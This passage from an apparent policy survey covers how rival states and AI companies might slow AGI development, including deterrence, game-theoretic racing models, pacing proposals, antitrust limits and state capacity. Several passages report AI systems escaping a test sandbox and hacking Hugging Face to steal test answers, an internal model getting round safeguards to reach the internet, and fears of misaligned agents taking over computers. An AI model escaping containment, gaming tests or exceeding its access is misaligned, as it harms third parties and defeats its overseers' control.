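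*Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protected themselves well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only military strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects too heavily, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that a government that wants MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also makes it easier for a rival to steal the technology. One defender of MAIM accepts this and suggests that stealing a model could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

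Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could hope to disarm the other with a first strike, so he wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and both powers to promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Mazarr would find an underground data centre reassuring, whereas Hendrycks would see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

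Much of the disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would suddenly leave China defenceless. If he is right, threatening war over any one of them is reckless. If AI research becomes self-accelerating and a small lead turns into a huge one, well-protected data centres would prevent a rival from stopping the leader. Resilience also does little by itself to slow a developer that is losing control of its system.

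Delaney roughly estimates the likelihood of MAIM in three steps. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The numbers are personal guesses, and the second depends on the third because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Delaney's successful outcome also includes actual attacks, whereas ideally the threat alone would be enough.

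### When the progress comes from algorithms

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Arnold notes that it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Anyone counting China's chips and data centres might have underestimated what DeepSeek could do.

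R1 is only a partial test because it was hardly a secret bid for dominance. It helped a follower catch up, and DeepSeek released it openly. Hendrycks and Khoja could also point out that fully automated research needs a great deal of compute, whatever the algorithm. A rival might see the data centre, but it would be hard to tell from outside whether it was being used to serve customers or to develop a more advanced model.

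Disabling such a project is also harder, because researchers who lose their computers still know how the algorithm works, and if it needs little compute they can start again at a smaller site. Attacking hardware therefore achieves less as algorithms become more efficient. MIRI's proposal to limit compute early has the same weakness, because researchers could eventually find ways to do more within the limit.

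### When the project is spread over many sites

A rival could detect a project spread across dozens of sites and still be unable to stop it. It would have to find and disable enough of the sites at about the same time, and each additional attack would risk more escalation. The rival would face a similar problem if a country had several capable companies. If China disabled Anthropic's data centres, OpenAI and Google could carry on, so China might have to attack much of the American AI industry to gain a useful delay.

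Defenders of MAIM rely partly on compute currently being concentrated in large data centres. Delaney agrees that this makes compute relatively easy to attack, but thinks the United States might move AI development underground or spread training over many places. One reply to the essay he wrote with Wildeford suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised, or that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre its rival tried to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI-assisted verification for a future in which AI needs less centralised compute. Arnold objects that the verification tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

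China also rents chips in data centres abroad. An American attack on those data centres would hit countries that may have no part in the dispute, but the United States could instead try to persuade or compel the companies that rent out the chips to cut China off. A widely spread project is therefore hard to destroy but may still depend on suppliers that a rival can influence.

### Deterrence with and without an agreement

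Deterrence appeals to some people as a substitute for a treaty because it requires little trust. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal versions of MAIM require no new treaty, since states can already spy and prepare sabotage on their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threats of sabotage as a possible default, but says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it.

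Others want force to back up an agreement. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with member states willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Governments would then agree on the rule before anyone enforced it, and inspections could supply better evidence than spying alone. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants states to agree publicly that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. He thinks this would reinforce any other agreement the states made.

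Deterrence and agreements can overlap. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as "scaffolding" for agreements, because governments have little reason to accept inspections until a threat makes refusing them risky. If MIRI's circularity objection is right, threats may not be enough to make governments accept them. Delaney thinks that even if MAIM emerges, it will need verification to last for years or decades, since each side will otherwise feel pressure to cheat first.

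He also thinks a deal may be possible, because if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American data centres, it would probably be willing to limit its own AI development in return for American restraint. If China attacked while racing ahead itself, the United States would have much less reason to back down.

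## When rivals can hold back together

Rivals can sometimes hold back without an outside enforcer, because each expects that if it races ahead, the other will too. Newer models let developers watch one another and change course, rather than choose only once. In these models, restraint depends on how dangerous racing is, how quickly each side notices what the other does, whether each believes the other would ever stop, and how much time there is to respond if one side cheats.

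### How much danger it takes

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at any time, and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control more capable systems and as institutions prepare for them.

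There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it passes that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing generally means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping development. Here it means both firms advance at speed g, the same speed as safety.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own capability increases, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability increases. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Let λ be the hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per year once capability has passed safety, and suppose it stays the same however far capability gets ahead of safety.

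If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, the rate is g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, at the price of a yearly risk λ of losing everything. Joint pacing pays more than joint racing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, profits grow by about 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. Below that threshold, the firms cannot sustain a promise to pace, because a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, and that is already more than it would earn by pacing.

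When the hazard is above 0.05, both firms would earn more by pacing, but they can still end up racing because neither can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose a firm's rival will race regardless. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profits whether or not the firm slows down, so slowing down loses it (1 − g)α, or 0.15, of its own growth. In return it gets at most a short safe period, which lasts until the rival catches up if the firm was ahead. If the two were level, the rival's AI moves past safety at once and the danger is unchanged. As long as the hazard is below 0.15, the firm therefore does best by racing too.

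| Hazard in the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.05** | Racing |
| **0.05 to 0.15** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 0.15** | Pacing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead would score 0.3396 by pacing until a rival committed to racing caught up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. That tiny difference is enough to keep both firms racing. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

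These results apply to firms whose capability starts level with safety. If capability is already far ahead of safety, a leader that pauses faces both continued danger and lost growth until safety catches up, so it may prefer to race forever, even when the hazard is high. Pacing is therefore easier to start before capability gets far ahead.

Faster safety research also helps, because it makes pacing less costly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

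Cooperation between firms isn't always safe, though. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at dangerous development than by pacing. An agreement that benefits both firms may therefore be bad for everyone else.

### Models that rivals cannot see

A threat known as a grim trigger can keep the firms pacing in the middle range. If either one speeds up, both race from then on. The threat works less well if a firm can speed up unnoticed. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that cheats can race throughout the delay, and it keeps the lead it built even after its rival responds.

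If the firms in the example discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, the paper's formula implies that pacing cannot survive any delay when the hazard is 0.05. It can survive a delay of up to one year at 0.06, up to nearly six years at 0.10, and of any length above 0.15. Secrecy therefore matters most when racing is only slightly worse than pacing.

The model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody, which is doubtful if its developer already uses it for research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company, report on their internal progress.

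### Who stops first

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July 2026, is about two firms that each race until they stop permanently, rather than slowing down. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

Suppose the danger has grown so great that each firm would stop if the other did. If each would immediately see the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. Even so, competition will have pushed the technology at least as far as a monopolist would have, and usually further.

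This logic is weaker when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. If one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers until it finds out, and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes, though they could also both stop.

In the paper's main numerical example, if the model's unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year. Endless racing is then stable only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner, the race always ends, but a little late, because each firm would rather stop second.

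Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. To avoid this, one firm can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof.

Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also weakens an agreement to stop on a set date, because each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it has checked that its rival has stopped. Waiting is too dangerous to be worthwhile if checking takes years, but if it takes months, both firms may prefer to wait, and then neither stops.

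The paper's formulas give the following values for the same example. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Average time to learn of a stop | Lowest trust at which the race can end | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 7.5% | Both stop on an agreed date |
| **2 years** | 8.7% | Both stop on an agreed date |
| **1 year** | 11.1% | One firm stops first |
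| **6 months** | 7.9% | One firm stops first |
| **1 month** | 5.2% | One firm stops first |

Two firms with 9 per cent trust could stop together if detection took two years, but would race to disaster if it took one year. If it took six months, they could stop together again. So a modest improvement in monitoring can make matters worse, while a large one helps. In the pacing model, faster detection never hurts, because each firm knows the other is rational and either can speed up again.

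Such low trust is enough only because racing is nearly hopeless in this example. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45 per cent instead of 63, the trust needed with instant news would rise from about 5 to 13 per cent.

Whether rivals hold back also depends on whether AI systems stay dangerous after development stops. If they do, a firm weighs only the extra danger of going further. Fudenberg and Koh find that in that case a severe but constant danger cannot stop the race, and that raising the danger at every level of technology can prolong it, because a firm that may soon lose everything anyway has little left to protect by stopping.

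### How near AGI seems

RAND's work on the United States and China also considers when AGI might arrive. In a repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries choose in every round whether to accelerate. Each round has the same chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once.

In a simplified case, repeating the game lowers the shared cost needed for restraint. Let G be the gain from accelerating alone, c the shared cost, and q the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Suppose also that the countries' earnings from AI before AGI arrives don't depend on what they choose. Restraint then requires c > G in the one-shot game but only c > qG in the repeated game, because one round of cheating rarely coincides with the arrival of AGI.

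If G is 2 and c is 0.5, the countries race in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, they can hold back if the chance of AGI in each round, q, is 10 per cent (qG = 0.2), but not if it is 30 per cent (qG = 0.6), so restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer.

Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI seems far off, restraint can last if two countries earn more before it arrives by both being cautious than by both accelerating. Restraint is harder to sustain if a country can earn a lot by accelerating alone. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue suggests that restraint will be difficult, since a country that sped up while its rival waited might win many of the rival's customers.

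The temptation to cheat is probably stronger in reality than in the model. In the model, a country that accelerates for a round without reaching AGI starts the next round no closer to it than its rival, whereas a real developer would keep its head start. Each country can also respond after a single round, and punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

In a later RAND model, Root finds that repeated play instead makes the contest between the United States and China more unstable, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

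### How long an agreement can last

Even if both countries want a pause, it may become harder to keep as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag. The follower would slow down because it makes most of its early progress, 81 per cent in the model, by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

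Now suppose both countries pause for 36 months. The gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. The later a country began secretly exceeding the agreed limits, the faster it would progress. One year into the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months, and two years in, it falls to 5.7 months.

The leader's response window shrinks with it. Gan counts the window from the start of the breakout, so it has to be long enough for the leader to discover the cheating and respond.

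In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from a breakout that its rival fails to answer. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0 from the race that follows. Breaking out stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

As the window shrinks, keeping that chance at 32 per cent takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more a pause is worth to it than a race. The cost reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

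| Case | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never worth starting |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Follower does as much safety research as leader** | 25.5 |
| **Follower has as much compute as leader** | Never worth starting |

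After month 31.8, a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled end of the pause, and the model no longer applies. For comparison, Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the clock, which runs only because each side's secret programme could become faster. The result for a follower with equal compute also suggests that American export controls could play a role in an agreement. With fewer chips, China would need longer to catch up, although it might demand an end to the controls as a condition of joining.

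The calibration is illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project scenario he also used in his model of racing labs, and chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself. His main example assumes less danger than the scenario, which has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

With the scenario's own risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. If the risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because the countries gain too little from it to justify the monitoring.

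Another doubtful assumption is that the follower wins something decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated throughout the 36 months would still reach the most advanced milestone second, because the leader has far more compute and would overtake it after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating. A more robust conclusion seems to be that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows, even when the visible gap between the two countries doesn't change.

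The benefit of a pause also depends on whether, once it ends, the first country to finish can keep the other's AI from causing a global catastrophe. Gan calculates that a 24-month mutual pause would cut the chance of such a catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country can do this, but only from 99 to 79 per cent if it cannot.

### Where the models fall short

All these models have two players, but several American and Chinese companies are near the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh show that their argument for stopping works for any number of firms if everyone sees every stop and knows that the others are rational. But distrust is harder to overcome in a larger group. If a company thinks each of its five rivals has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, and these chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is 59 per cent.

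Each player is also a single decision-maker with fixed aims. A real government has to get its companies to comply, and those companies may lobby against the agreement or move work abroad. The government may also lose power. A five-year pause would outlast an American presidential term, so China would have to consider whether the next president would keep it.

Domestic rules can also increase danger when a foreign rival is racing. In one of Gan's simulations, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent if nobody else is racing. If the follower is racing, the same rule raises the global danger from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in development and lets a less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

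Disagreement about the risk may be the most serious omission. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the dangers and benefits the same way, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the countries' choices. In the earlier example of two firms with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15, one firm might believe the hazard is 0.10 while the other believes it is 0.02. The less worried firm expects to earn more by racing than by pacing, so it will race however worried its rival is. Better monitoring would not change that decision, but evidence that the danger is greater than the firm believes might.

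Fudenberg and Koh built both models around firms and suggested only in footnotes that the results might apply to the United States and China. Some of the logic carries over. If states care mainly about being ahead of each other, a rival's progress hurts almost as much as a state's own progress helps, so β is nearly as large as α. If both race, they gain almost nothing, so even a slight danger makes joint pacing better for both. The upper threshold, (1 − g)α, does not change, so they could still end up in a race that neither wants.

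But a firm in these models can lose only its profits, and it can respond to a rival only by changing its own speed. A state may fear for its independence, and it can sabotage or attack the rival's data centres.

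## Proposals for developers to slow down together

Since July 2026, leaders and employees of rival AI companies have proposed slowing down together. Most call this pacing rather than a pause, because development would continue at a limited speed. When one company holds back alone, as Anthropic did by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from most customers, its rivals remain free to carry on.

Supporters of pacing may have in mind a rate of progress faster than today's. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describing a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This would be a slowdown if AI systems that do AI research would otherwise speed up progress even more.

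### Earlier promises and calls to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would make the race safer by reducing the number of teams. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the charter defines neither what makes a project safety-conscious nor how close to AGI it must be. OpenAI can therefore always decide that no rival qualifies.

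In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to spend six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 50,000 people signed, but the leading developers carried on. The institute later called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

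In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act coherently and deceive, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. The drawback of waiting for models worth studying is that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to start before capability gets far ahead of safety.

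### The July letter and the September plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the letter asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It had 1,224 signatories at first, and Willison later counted 1,324.

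Nearly half of the letter's early signatures came from Anthropic, and hardly any came from SpaceX, which owns xAI. By one rough count based on LinkedIn figures, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to today's hacking incidents or to AI replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the letter is ambiguous but thinks it had to be to get so many people to sign.

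Amodei published his own plan on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

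His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
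3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step addresses the secrecy problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm can race unnoticed until it releases its new system. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and in October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Competitors would not normally learn this about each other.

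Parekh recounts that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax. A company that endorses a joint slowdown commits itself to little while nobody has agreed on the terms. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet.

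### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
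| **Testing and auditing** | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a release or further training |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Employee-like access for outside evaluators |
| **Speed limit** | A waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one |
| **Pacing** | Capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security |

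Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. If a developer finishes a new model every 180 days, a 14-day wait means its capability researchers have to use the previous model 8 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait means half the time. If AI research sped up until a new model arrived every 14 days, even a 14-day wait would keep them a full generation behind. The rule therefore slows development only slightly at today's pace and most when self-improvement is fastest.

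Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei writes that no safety incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei reckons that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

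These measures differ in how much they slow development. Pausing releases costs Anthropic revenue but doesn't stop it from using a model internally. Delaying pretraining slows development more directly, although researchers can still improve existing models. Moving senior capability researchers to other work makes those improvements harder. Amodei calls the measures experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

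On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards.

### Other ways to set the pace by law

AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* includes a much stricter waiting period, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another option is to regulate how companies use their compute. For example, they might have to use 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities.

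Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so AI Futures proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research using the 25 per cent of compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would be paying for discoveries that its rivals could use for free. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

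AI Futures would ideally limit risk itself, though it thinks this would be harder to do well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which might have to stay below 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months. AI Futures acknowledges that this is enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It arrived at its own figure by asking how much the United States could reduce an assumed 75 per cent risk while staying ahead of China.

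### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many such agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. A joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit output.

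Felstead assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a dangerous test result at one developer leads the others to pause as well:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| **Each company decides for itself, under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **The companies sign a contract to pause** | Considerable |
| **Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them** | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the companies' case |
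| **The law requires a pause** | None |

METR's work at Anthropic does not tie that company's speed to anyone else's. If several companies gave METR access and promised that all of them would slow down whenever it found a serious problem at one, the arrangement would resemble the shared auditor in the third row. Even OpenAI's charter might raise legal problems. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but helping a rival would require the rival's consent, and a court might consider their arrangement an agreement to restrict output.

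The simplest remedy for the antitrust problem is for the government to require the slowdown. It could also publish guidance on what companies may do together, as Anthropic has requested, but this would not fully protect them because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, suggests an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. The agreement would give companies narrow exemptions from antitrust law so they could share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays.

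The exemptions would need to be narrow because companies can use safety as a cover for raising prices. Felstead's example is two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so they can fund more safety research, which would be illegal despite the good intention. A private agreement also might not be safe, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at dangerous development than by pacing.

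### Incumbents, holdouts and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A common speed limit could help preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei can reply that he wants outsiders to have the power to block Anthropic's models, and that the company's delays have so far held back only itself. His proposed law would also exempt small companies until they approached the frontier, although they would then face burdens that the leaders had avoided at the same stage. Karpf's objection is strong against letting companies choose the rules, but much weaker against a pace set by law.

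Voluntary pacing also binds only the developers that agree to it. The Straits Times links Anthropic's use of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure to keep up and satisfy investors. Earlier promises offer little reassurance. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their companies had all promised to stop under certain conditions, and asked them to do so. OpenAI had recently locked down its Astra model because it had reached the company's "critical" threshold, but thezvi reports that Altman still intended to release it soon.

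The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a company should stop even if nobody has promised to follow, because the danger is already so great and one company's decision makes it easier for others to stop. The second reason holds if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to make voluntary cooperation profitable. An independent broker would help developers share compute and data, charge them for the extra danger their faster progress creates, and spend the money on alignment research. In his model, the mechanism fails if too much of that research also improves capabilities, even with a bigger budget.

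The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he combines pacing with strict export controls. AI Futures replies that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Gan's calibration partly supports this, but in his simulation a purely domestic limit on risk still increased global danger when the follower kept racing. AI Futures would therefore loosen the American limit if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

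How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on the measure. A 90-day waiting period would shrink it by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with an older model. If Anthropic's six-week delay also pushed back its next release by six weeks, and every American rival delayed by the same amount, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in public models would shrink by nearly half.

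### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei published his plan. The term "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers to all AI. The six companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

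The accord originally had no deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for oversight are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), so the auditors may start work before there are common standards to check against. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

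A company can meet all of these commitments and still train its next model as soon as it likes, with as much compute as it can buy. Nvidia signed the accord even though Huang opposed Amodei's plan to pace the frontier. External auditors could help with pacing later, because any limit on compute or on AI-run research would need people inside the companies to check it. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine. A binding version would slow development only if it limited speed or let auditors stop a training run.

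## State capacity: what governing AGI requires and what governments have

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, judge it, and carry out its decisions. Most research on it concerns taxes, policing and war. The sociologist Michael Mann argued in 1984 that states have two kinds of power. Despotic power lets rulers act without negotiating with anyone, while infrastructural power lets them carry out decisions throughout the country. A medieval king could execute a rival but could not have collected an income tax. The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, who have measured state capacity across countries, divide it into the ability to raise money, coerce people and administer. The countries where companies are building AGI have plenty of money and police, but they may lack officials who can tell whether a new model is dangerous.

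Capacity differs from political will, because a government may be able to act and choose not to. It also differs from strict law, because a government can have one without the other. In 2025 the American government's AI testing centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The testing was voluntary. A law banning dangerous models would do little in a country where no official could recognise one.

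### Why a treaty depends on control at home

Governments would sign a treaty on AGI, but companies would have to carry out much of it. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, where a government decides to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get its own country to comply. Suppose the United States promises China that no American developer will train a model above a certain size, and one does so anyway. The United States has then broken its promise, even if every official meant to keep it, and the agreement ends if China follows a grim-trigger strategy and answers any breach by racing.

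The risk of a breach adds up quickly across companies and years. If six companies each have a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limit in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance that all six comply that year is 74 per cent. The chance that all six comply throughout a five-year pause is 21 per cent. If each company's yearly chance is 99 per cent, the five-year chance rises to 74 per cent.

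A capable government can prevent some breaches of an agreement and stop others early. It can also tell its rival what happened, with evidence, before the rival assumes the worst. A government that relies on press reports to learn what its own companies are doing cannot do this. A state could also use weak control as an excuse, letting a company do what the state had promised not to do.

China has more despotic power over its companies than the United States has over its own. That would help it stop an AGI project, but officials would first have to find the project and understand it.

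### Who found out about the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in a test environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the models involved as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

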